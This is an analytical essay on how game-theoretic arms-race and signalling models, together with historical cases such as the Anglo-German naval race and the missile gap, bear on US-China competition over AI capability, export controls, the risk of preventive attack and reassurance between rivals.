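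If private funding ended, Washington would have to decide whether to fund the race with public money. In the invented example, losing the commercial income returns the net cost to 10, and a government would continue only if it valued the prize at more than 100 or badly feared losing. Until Washington made that choice, a fall in investment would be weak evidence of its intentions.

In an essay for the Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies, Peter Quaranto cites the "massive financial costs" of an unrestrained AI arms race as one reason for more cooperation. The argument is stronger for military systems, which have no commercial customers to offset their cost, than for models that businesses pay to use. Quaranto also warns of accidents and unintended escalation, which might harm both rivals.

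### Restraint or weakness

Beijing can follow American AI spending fairly easily. The large companies report it every quarter, and 金融界 had covered the sell-off, the elections and the Texas proposals within three days of the vote. A ministry or a privately owned company in either country can hide much more of its spending.

How Beijing should interpret a fall in American spending depends on why spending fell. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States is peaceful. Investors then withdraw, and American spending collapses. In those conditions, a peaceful United States would cut back 90 percent of the time, and a predatory one would do so 85 percent of the time because it too has run short of money. By Bayes' rule, China's estimate rises only from 40 to 41 percent.

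China might still feel safer, because a rival with fewer data centres could do less harm. That relief would last only until the money came back. China might also see the fall as a chance to get ahead and spend more, in which case American weakness would prolong the race.

On November 5th, the main index of American chip companies fell 12.2 percent, while Hong Kong's technology index rose 5.6 percent. Analysts still thought the United States had a commanding lead in infrastructure and capital, according to International Business Times' *China Tech Stocks Surge as Wall Street's $3 Trillion AI Rout Deepens*. China's AI shares had also collapsed in late October, leaving an index of them 40 percent below its July peak. Traders were judging profits, so their reaction is weak evidence of how officials in Beijing saw the November slump.

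A rival would find it harder to attribute a spending cut to weakness if the government or company making it could clearly afford to continue. If the cut came when money was short, the rival could learn more by watching whether spending recovered once finances improved.

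## Recognised gaps in power

A race can end early if one side learns from it that the other will always be able to build more. The weaker side can then accept worse terms and stop spending on a race it expects to lose. But if both sides see a gap in power coming, one of them may attack before it opens.

### How a race can reveal strength

Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models the peaceful outcome. It formalises the deterrence model, which game theorists had studied less than the spiral model.

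In *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, Arlt (2018) models two states, A and B, that dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A makes a demand, which B accepts or refuses. A spends part of its income on arms, and then B does the same. The more a state spends, the better its chance of winning a war. A then makes a second offer, after which either side may attack. B knows what A wants and what a war would cost, but does not know whether A is rich or poor.

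Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side holds half, and a war would cost each of them 10. These numbers are invented and leave out the price of most of the arms. If A is rich, it can build enough arms for a 70 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A, more than the 50 it has, so its threat to attack is believable. War is worth only 20 to B. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both than fighting, and A gets 80 because it makes the last offer. If A is poor, its chance of winning is at most 55 percent. War is then worth 45 to A, less than it already has, so the division doesn't change.

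B's first decision depends on how likely it thinks A is to be rich. Suppose A opens by demanding 70. If B gives in, it keeps 30. If B refuses and A is rich, B ends up with 20, minus perhaps 5 for extra arms. If B refuses and A is poor, B keeps 50. Refusing is better as long as B puts the chance that A is rich below 57 percent. A sceptical B therefore refuses, both sides arm, and A's spending shows what it can afford. A more trusting B gives in at once, which avoids an arms race but may reward a bluff.

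Kydd proves that, in this setting, doubt about one side's income can cause an arms race but not a war, because the race removes the doubt before either side decides whether to attack. The proof assumes that the states can divide the prize in any proportion, both dislike risk, each sees what the other has spent, they arm only once, and B is never in doubt about A's aims. Kydd concludes that agreements are hardest to reach when states most need them, and that a race may lower the risk of war by reducing uncertainty. Both conclusions favour critics of arms control.

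Kydd's earlier model, from 1997, formalises the spiral model and has a different outcome. Arlt explains that in this model striking first brings an advantage, and two contented but suspicious states arm, take each other's weapons as a sign of greed, and attack. A race can therefore reveal a rival's resources while making its intentions look worse than they are.

The 2000 model also leaves out what happens if the loser tries again. In *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper, Fearon (2011) lets two fully informed states add weapons year after year and attack whenever they like. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. Two equal states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. That level is the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1), so the states stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times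 the defender's force, and at eleven each if it needs only 1.1 times. In a richer version of the model, they may fight at the outset if reaching a stable level would cost too much. When one state can build faster than the other, the race may end in peace or war, so that advantage does not always produce a settlement.

### When both sides see the shift coming

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a commitment problem leads two fully informed states to preventive war. In the model, the states divide a yearly stream of benefits while their relative power changes. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can use force to secure a share permanently, but doing so destroys part of the stream.

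In this situation, the rising state has to make concessions to keep the declining state from starting a war that it could still win today. The rising state will want to stop making these concessions once it is strong.

Let the benefits be worth 1 each year, and let δ be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. The whole stream is then worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Let D be what the declining state could secure by fighting now, and R what the rising state could secure by fighting next year. The rising state can give up all of this year's benefits, but from next year it will not accept less than R. Peace this year therefore requires

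1 + δ(B − R) ≥ D

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the whole stream of benefits, B, is worth 10. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stream and the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning today. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to it. If the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 30 to 80 percent next year, its value for fighting then, R, is 6.4, and the most it can believably offer now is 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24. This is less than 5.6, so the declining state attacks. If the same rise were spread evenly over five years, the rising state could make an acceptable offer every year. The figures are invented, but they show why Powell requires a shift in power to be both large and rapid.

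In such cases, more information can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain in the 1930s was at first unsure what Germany wanted. As Britain became more certain, it became more willing to fight, because the most it would concede was less than Hitler would accept.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, challenges Powell's explanation by asking why a rising state would not limit its own future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. A rising AI power could try the same, if its rival believed its promise to do so. Leventoğlu and Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace*, object that Powell's theory does not explain how fighting would solve the problem that caused it.

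Kydd's and Powell's results are compatible. In Kydd's model, the states are unsure who is stronger now, and they can settle once they find out. In Powell's model, they agree about the present balance, but one fears what the other will do when that balance changes. A race can therefore lead to a settlement if it reveals a stable gap, or to an attack if the gap is about to reverse.

### The Anglo-German naval race

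Before the First World War, Germany conceded its naval race with Britain, and the two countries fought anyway.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete from a more equal start, and from 1908 it planned to begin four large ships a year. British politicians argued in 1909 over whether to order four or six in reply, and eventually ordered eight. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. It would also build two for every one that Germany added to its existing programme.

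Early in 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, who had designed the German fleet programme, told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and Germany about 17, counting the faster battlecruisers. (Counts differ by a few ships.)

This concession resembles the outcome in Kydd's model. Britain had shown that it would outbuild every German increase, while Germany was short of tax revenue and needed money for its army. The encyclopedia article *Arms Race* calls the naval race the classic example of the spiral model, but notes that researchers now put more weight on strategic calculation than on psychological bias. Tirpitz's acceptance of the ratio fits that later view better.

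After the ratio of ships was settled, Britain still feared what Germany might do on the Continent. Germany shifted its effort from the navy to the army, and its army law of 1913 added well over 100,000 men. But the trend on land ran against Germany, as Russia was rearming and extending its railways towards the German border. German planners expected Russia to be much stronger by about 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, wanted war sooner rather than later.

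Moltke reasoned much like the declining state in Powell's model. Historians disagree about how far such reasoning drove Germany's decisions in July 1914. Germany's acceptance that its navy was weaker than Britain's did not ease its fear of the Russian army.

### The missile gap

Americans began to fear a missile gap in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

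American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. These helped to produce the 1961 count of four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones, a gap in America's favour.

The photographs corrected the American belief without a war, but they did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

The Soviet government also did not give up once the true nuclear balance became public. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, said that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The following year the Soviet Union sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think it did so partly to narrow the gap quickly. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

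Germany conceded its naval race with Britain when it was behind by 16 to 10, but the Soviet Union kept racing the United States in nuclear weapons when it was behind by ten to one. The size of the gap cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that Germany expected Britain to respond to every new German ship, while Soviet leaders believed they could catch up and were willing to pay for it. Two cases are too few to prove this, and the weapons also differed, since a modest nuclear force can deter a larger one in a way that a smaller battle fleet cannot.

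### Measuring the gap in AI

Satellites cannot show which side is ahead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and they expect governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In a crisis, both sides could think they had a good chance of winning, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

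China's gap with the United States looks small in model capability but large in computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In its May 2025 data on large computing clusters, which covered only a minority of the world's clusters, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity and China about 15 percent. These figures may have changed since.

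Test scores and computing power give different estimates of the gap between countries, partly because a model's test scores reflect research and training already done, while computing power affects what a country can train next and how many users or military units it can serve at once. A developer with fewer chips can stay close by using them more efficiently, renting capacity abroad, or learning from methods that others have published. These methods may be enough to build one excellent model but not to run millions of copies of it.

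A gap in capability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. If the leading models improve by 10 points a year on some test, a six-month lag equals 5 points. At twice that rate of progress, the same lag equals 10 points.

People sometimes mistake the lag of open models behind closed ones for a lag between countries. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run it. Many leading Chinese models are open, while the leading American ones are mostly closed, so the two comparisons often involve the same models. But American companies also release open models, and Chinese companies can keep their best work private. A rival that sees only a country's released models knows the minimum that country can do, but may underestimate its best work.

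Military use is harder still to compare. China publishes no budget figure that can be compared with American spending on military AI, and both countries classify much of what their forces use. Test scores and chip counts can't substitute for this information, because armed forces still have to buy a system, connect it to their equipment and train people to use it. An army that already uses an older model throughout its logistics and targeting may get more from AI than one still waiting for approval to use a better model.

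### Close enough to catch up

A lag of seven months gives Beijing little reason to concede. If Chinese companies can match the most advanced American models within a year, Chinese leaders can reasonably expect that more chips or a new method would close the gap. Rendall and colleagues note the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build very advanced systems on widely available hardware.

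This optimism could be misplaced if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then become a large one before the follower catches up. Past lags would be a poor guide to future ones. Researchers disagree about how much AI can speed up research while chips, electricity and experiments remain scarce, and the argument depends on this.

The gap may not reflect what each side can do, because a race tests that only if both are trying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They find little sign of this in China's public statements or actions, and warn that talk of a race could push China into one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but a lead over a rival that has not committed its full resources is a poor guide to what would happen if it did.

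*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, contains opposing views on whether racing faster would make the balance of power clearer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

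Kreps's argument resembles Kydd's, but in Kydd's model each state can see what the other has built. A fast, secret race would bring the accidents Brundage fears and would not reveal the information Kreps wants. Pressure to win also gives both sides more reason to hide what they have.

An American lead in AI would be more likely to produce a settlement if it kept widening for several years while China was plainly trying to close it. Britain outbuilt the German navy in a similar way before the First World War. Beijing would learn much less from one impressive new American model.

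### Holding a lead with export controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It aims to keep its lead by slowing China as well as by building faster at home.

Suppose American computing capacity starts at five times China's and grows by 50% a year, while China's doubles every year. China would catch up in under six years. If export controls held China's growth to 50% a year as well, the ratio would stay at five to one. The growth rates are invented, but they illustrate that the controls would have to keep slowing China's growth for as long as Washington needs the lead to last.

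American export controls complicate the lesson China draws from being behind. A Chinese official can blame a shortage of computing power on an American policy, which may change, rather than on a lasting Chinese weakness. The sensible response is then to build a domestic chip industry, buy through intermediaries or wait for the United States to lift the controls. German leaders in 1913 had no comparable excuse for their smaller navy, because Britain had outbuilt them.

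Washington has eased its restrictions on chip exports several times. Rendall and colleagues cite its decision to let Nvidia ship powerful H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. They take such loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Beijing might read it that way too, or might conclude that American chip companies had lobbied successfully.

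In Powell's terms, a state that fears being overtaken can use export controls to slow the shift in power without attacking. The controls can also frighten the other side. If China believed they would leave it permanently behind just as AI became decisive, it would be the declining state. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

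### Would a lead provoke an attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a bid for AI dominance would probably provoke an attack, because no great power would let a rival build AI that could overpower it. The threatened state would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The three believe that fear of such attacks could deter both sides from seeking dominance. The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, by contrast, rate the risk of preventive attack as low.

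There are several good reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that many policymakers dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme. And both leading countries have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

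Powell's condition shows how much the destructiveness of nuclear war matters. In the earlier example, war destroyed a fifth of the benefits, and fighting was worth 5.6 to the declining state. If war destroyed 90 percent instead, fighting would be worth 0.7. The rising state could keep the peace by offering the declining state this year's benefits alone, which are worth 1, even if it was certain to take everything afterwards.

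Past behaviour gives the doubters some support. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating war and sabotage as the same kind of act. A cyberattack on a training run would destroy far less than a war, and the attacker might hope to deny it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that covert attacks weaken deterrence because the victim may not know whom to punish. Burdette and Demelash could therefore be right about war while Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about sabotage. However, sabotage that only delays a rival would secure much less than a victory in Powell's model, and the attacker might have to repeat it, risking retaliation each time.

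Nuclear deterrence would lose much of its calming effect if AI could defeat it. Some analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defence reliable. James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks this is unlikely because the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. These are strong reasons not to attack with a new AI system, but they may not reassure a government that fears being attacked. Mueller and Brundage both warn that leaders may act on the belief that a rival is about to neutralise their deterrent, whether or not that is true.

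Rendall and colleagues consider preventive war doubtful under present conditions, but think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is most likely if it became evident that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In that case, clearer evidence of the gap would increase the danger.

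## Costly signals of peaceful intent

A state or AI developer can measure a rival's strength accurately and still not know how the rival would use it. A peaceful rival would like to show that it is peaceful, but a predatory one also gains from looking peaceful, so the two may behave alike for years.

### What talk can and cannot do

The easiest way for a government to try to reassure a rival is to say that it means no harm, but governments that are preparing to attack say this too. If peaceful and hostile governments make the same statement, the rival learns nothing from it. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it does not directly change anyone's payoffs, including the sender's.

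Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that adversaries can inform each other through private diplomacy, though many scholars have concluded that they cannot. He uses an exchange from the autumn of 1876 to explain why. Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. No German voters heard this, and the wording was too vague for Germany to lose much of its reputation by backing down. Yet Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria. One Russian diplomat said that Russia dropped the idea of declaring war because of Bismarck's warning.

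Trager argues that the message was informative because a threat can damage the wider relationship. A threatened state may look for new allies, build arms or strike first. A state that cares little about a dispute won't want to take those risks, so a threat is some evidence that the sender cares a great deal. Trager compares this to a job applicant who claims to have flying experience. Applicants have reason to exaggerate, but they have less reason if they would have to fly the plane themselves.

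Friendly assurances are usually weak evidence of peaceful intent, because they tend to make the listener relax, which a predatory state also wants. An assurance might be more informative if it risked offending another state. A German promise of neutrality in 1876, for example, could have ended Germany's friendship with Austria-Hungary if Vienna had found out. The absence of threats isn't reassuring either. In Trager's model, a state that is determined to fight sometimes hides its intention so that its opponent won't prepare.

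### Why peaceful states can take more risks

An action can persuade a rival that words would not convince, if a predatory state would lose more than it gained by copying the action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 6 to a peaceful state and 4 to a predatory one. A signal that requires a sacrifice of 5 would distinguish them, because the peaceful state would gain 1 by sending it and the predatory state would lose 1. If the sacrifice were only 3, both would send the signal, and if it were 7, neither would.

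The example assumes that a peaceful state values trust more than a predatory one does, which is a large assumption because a predatory state can exploit the trust it wins. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives a more general condition. Two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

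Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains how it works. Two states play two rounds, and in each round they choose simultaneously whether to hold back or race. In the second round, a state gets 0 if both race and −1 if it alone holds back. A peaceful state gets 2 from shared restraint and 1 from racing alone, while a predatory state gets 1 from shared restraint and 2 from racing alone. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round compared with the second.

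Suppose that peaceful states hold back in the first round, predatory states race, and a peaceful state then trusts only a rival that held back. The rival is again peaceful with probability p. A peaceful rival's trust is worth 2 in the second round to either type of state, because a peaceful state gets 2 by cooperating and a predatory state gets 2 by cheating. Trust is therefore worth 2p on average to either type.

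What differs is the cost of earning it. By holding back in the first round, a predatory state gives up α whatever its rival does. A peaceful state loses α if its rival races but gains α if its rival also holds back, so its average cost is α(1 − 2p). First-round restraint therefore separates the two types when

α(1 − 2p) ≤ 2p ≤ α

If p is 0.3, trust is worth 0.6. When the two rounds matter equally (α = 1), restraint lowers a peaceful state's payoff by 0.4 and a predatory state's by 1, so only the peaceful state holds back. When the first round matters a fifth as much as the second (α = 0.2), restraint lowers a predatory state's payoff by only 0.2, so it also holds back for a chance to cheat later. When the first round matters twice as much as the second (α = 2), a peaceful state would lose 0.8 by holding back, so it races out of fear. Restraint distinguishes the two types for any α between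 0.6 and 1.5.

Kydd concluded that two peaceful states can always find a first step of the right size, however little they trust each other. This seriously challenges offensive realists, who hold that states can't learn each other's intentions and must assume the worst. But the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. At a trust level of p = 0.05, the step size α has to lie between 0.10 and about 0.11.

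Governments must also choose from the steps available. If the smallest agreement on offer carried half the stakes of the main one, a peaceful state would take the risk only if it thought its rival was at least 17 percent likely to be peaceful. If each state thought the other less likely than that to be peaceful, neither would take the risk, even if both wanted peace.

The model also shows why wasting money may not reassure anyone. Trust is worth the same to both types of state, so a predatory state would pay any fixed expense that a peaceful one would. The problem is worse if being trusted would let a predatory state pursue decisive AI power unopposed. In Kydd's model, restraint persuades because it requires a predatory state to give up a chance to cheat.

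Reassuring acts are not always meant as signals. A state may cooperate in the first round partly for the immediate benefits.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, or sink costs, by spending something now. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more by separating when the cost is incurred from whether it depends on leaders keeping their word.

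| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a store for nuclear weapons at an ally's air base |
| Installment | Later | None | Guarding and maintaining the store each year |
| Tied hands | Later | The state pays nothing | Making a public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
| Reducible | Now | The state recovers or offsets the cost | Moving civilians out of danger, which makes a threatened war less costly to fight |

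Real signals usually combine several of these costs. The nuclear base has both a sunk cost and an installment cost, and Quek estimates that running one such base in Europe costs about $260 million a year. Installments are weaker than sunk costs in one respect, because a later government may stop paying them. They are most believable when stopping the payments would cost more than continuing them.

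During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced the harm to Americans if fighting broke out, which made the threat to fight more believable, though they did little to improve America's chances of winning a battle. Khrushchev received the hospital report, along with other intelligence, just before he decided to propose a settlement.

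These examples mostly concern threats and commitments to fight, but a promise of restraint can carry the same kinds of cost. A government that pays to retrain its weapons workers before a disarmament treaty takes effect incurs a reducible cost. The retraining makes disarming cheaper, and most of the money is wasted if the government changes its mind.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible at 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2.

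That difference is odd, because reducible and tied-hands costs differed only in timing in this experiment. Under both, a country ended up losing the stated amount if it broke its word and nothing if it kept it. Perhaps people doubt that anyone will collect a future penalty, but believe in money that has already been handed over.

Politicians may respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected their judgments. But this study and Quek's were both about a country's resolve to fight, so neither shows that the same costs would convince anyone that a country wants peace.

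### Why peace is harder to signal than resolve

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercion, even though states have a reason to exaggerate in both. A state wants to look more determined than it may be when it makes a threat, and more agreeable than it may be when it offers reassurance.

Part of the reason is that signaling peaceful intent can harm an honest sender. A leader who really intends to fight loses nothing by promising voters to do so. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces becomes weaker, and will regret it if its rival turns out to be predatory. Peaceful states therefore often refuse to make such cuts, so refusing no longer gives predatory states away.

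As a rising state grows stronger, its threats become easier to believe, but its assurances become harder to believe. When it cooperates, its rival can't tell whether it is peaceful or too weak, for now, to do anything else. Chinese restraint in AI while the country is short of advanced chips would be as hard to interpret as an American spending cut forced by investors.

An observer may also misread a friendly act because it doesn't know which issues the rival cares about. Suppose a rival accepts limits on one military use of AI. It might want restraint in general, or it might never have planned to use AI in that way. A predatory state has an incentive to encourage the first interpretation. In bargaining, by contrast, states benefit from being honest about which issues matter most to them, because they want concessions on those issues.

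Yoder also points out that a state has a reason to reassure its rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself at that state's expense. By this reasoning, American export controls on chips give Beijing a motive to reassure Washington, in the hope of getting the controls lifted. But a predatory China would have the same motive as a peaceful one, so Washington would have reason to discount whatever Beijing offered.

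Schelling noted that threats need reassurance too. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. If China thought the United States would keep its export controls in place whatever China did, the controls would give China no reason to hold back.

### Starting at home

A government too frightened to take a risk abroad may still be able to build trust through its policies at home. An arms cut is dangerous because the rival may exploit the gap instead of cutting too. The result of a domestic reform depends much less on what the rival does, so a peaceful government that thinks its rival is probably predatory can still carry out a large reform, even though it could make only a tiny arms cut.

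A domestic policy can signal peaceful intent only if a government's preferences at home are related to its preferences abroad. If governments that release political prisoners are less likely to attack their neighbours, releasing prisoners is evidence of peaceful intentions. Gorbachev's release of Soviet dissidents raised Western trust in this way.

Domestic reforms can reassure another government even if they are not liberal. In 1958, Egypt's President Nasser cracked down on Egyptian communists, and American officials who had compared him to Hitler only months earlier began to repair relations. South Korea's 1961 military coup and the economic reforms that followed renewed American officials' confidence in their ally. In both cases, the Americans saw a sign that the other government shared some of their goals.

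Domestic signals are easier to send but can be hard to interpret, since a failing economy or mass protests may force reform on a predatory government too. Rivals can also exploit some domestic policies. If the United States required months of safety testing before its companies could release a new AI model, a Chinese developer could use those months to catch up, so the rule would expose the United States in much the same way as an arms cut.

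### Testing Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, players learned whether they were peaceful or predatory and the chance that a randomly chosen partner was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 from shared restraint, 67 cents from racing alone, 33 cents if both raced and nothing for holding back alone. A predatory player earned 67 cents from shared restraint and $1 from racing alone. First-round earnings were these sums multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

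Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and stated how confident they were. A correct guess earned them 50 cents. The experiment combined three levels of trust with six levels of stakes. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the model predicts that two peaceful players will always cooperate in the second round.

The players responded to the stakes much as Kydd's theory suggests. At the lowest stakes, peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent, and partners became more trusting after seeing one. But peaceful players were much less willing to make the move when the stakes were that high. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

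Even so, they cooperated far less than the model predicts. Averaged over all levels of trust, second-round cooperation between peaceful players peaked at just over 40 percent. With high initial trust and the most favourable stakes, it reached 54 percent. With low trust, cooperation failed 60 to 80 percent of the time even at medium stakes. These results count against Kydd's optimism about very mistrustful states, although his model does imply that the range of workable first steps shrinks as trust falls.

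When cooperating in the first round was rational, peaceful players still raced 43 percent of the time. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, racing earned them an average of 65 cents, compared with 91 cents for cooperating.

Some of the players who raced seem to have been too pessimistic. After seeing a partner cooperate, racers raised their estimate of the chance that the partner was peaceful by 19 percentage points, while players who had cooperated raised theirs by 25. Racers also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for cooperators. Dislike of risk may explain some of the racing, but it doesn't explain the worse guesses. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about how rational states must behave but may describe how some people behave. A few such people make cooperation riskier for everyone else.

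Governments may follow the model more or less closely than students playing for small sums. Officials have more experience and more time to think, which could bring them closer to it. But a student who trusts the wrong partner loses a few cents, and the partner is a stranger with no history of hostility. Players also knew the exact chance that their partner was peaceful, which no government knows about its rival. The experiment is better evidence that medium stakes work best than of how often reassurance would succeed between the United States and China.

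### Signals and conflicts that have already begun

The laboratory games ended after two rounds, but real rivals meet repeatedly and can misread each other each time. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025), a purely theoretical paper, models this situation. In every period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. A "normal" group prefers peace if it feels safe enough, and a "bad" group always fights. People remember only how the other side seemed to behave in one earlier meeting, and that impression is sometimes wrong. An older person with an alarming memory can send a costly private reassurance before both sides act.

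A meeting that follows an alarming memory always ends in conflict without such signals, which prevent some of these conflicts. In one example with invented values that fit the model, the alarmed person sends the signal 60 percent of the time, and a normal listener responds to it with restraint 83 percent of the time. Two normal groups then fight in half of these meetings.

A signal prevents conflict only if its cost falls within a certain range. If the cost is too low, even a normal sender goes on to fight after sending the signal, and if it is too high, nobody sends it. With the same invented values, in which being attacked while at peace costs 1, the signal must cost between 0.2 and 0.6.

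According to Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, private signals do not shorten a conflict once it has begun. It ends only when somebody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens one time in ten, the average conflict lasts ten periods.

Their proof of this is doubtful because it assumes that every conflict between normal groups begins when signals cost too little to work. By their own formula, conflicts also begin when signals cost enough to work, because the alarmed side doesn't always send one. The next person with an alarming memory could then send a signal and end the fighting. The finding that signals prevent some conflicts does not depend on this step.

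The model's results change when signals sometimes leak. News of a signal that led to peace can lead every later generation to cooperate, while news of one that failed can lead them all to fight. The same conditions can produce either result, depending on how people expect each other to react to the news. A failed public gesture can therefore leave two rivals worse off than if nobody had tried, and Gyarmathy and Lukyanov favour private channels unless the public is likely to treat one success as a reason to forgive.

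### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War should begin reducing tension on its own, through small, public steps. He called this method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT.

Under this plan, a government first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces each step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. The rival must be able to verify each step. No step may leave the country unable to defend itself, and Osgood wanted the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. If the rival responds, the next steps can be bigger. If it doesn't, the government continues for a while, since a suspicious rival may need to see several steps before it believes any of them. If the rival tries to take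 advantage, the government resists firmly but no more than it has to, and then returns to the plan.

Kydd's model helps explain this method's appeal and its main weakness. Small steps suit a peaceful state that is too afraid to take large ones. But a predatory state gives up little by copying them, so the early exchanges should not change anyone's mind much. The evidence improves only as the steps grow and cheating becomes more tempting. Announcing each step in advance also ties a government's hands, because it will be publicly embarrassed if it doesn't follow through.

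Kennedy sent a similar signal in a speech on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet press printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming some Western broadcasts. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

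The sequence resembles Osgood's method, but it is weak evidence that the method caused the treaty. The three governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both sides eight months earlier. The United States had also finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so it gave up little by pausing. Kennedy's offer was also conditional, whereas Osgood wanted a state to take the first steps whatever its rival did.

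A leader who follows Osgood's advice takes a personal risk. *When Doves Cry* (Colaresi, 2004) uses event history analysis to examine which leaders of rival states lost power between 1950 and 1990, and when. Leaders who offered cooperation to a rival and got none in return were more likely to lose office than leaders who took a harder line. This is only an association, and some of those leaders may have made their offers because they were already in trouble at home. But if the offers themselves caused leaders to lose office, the risk is greatest during the period when Osgood wanted a government to keep making them without a reply.

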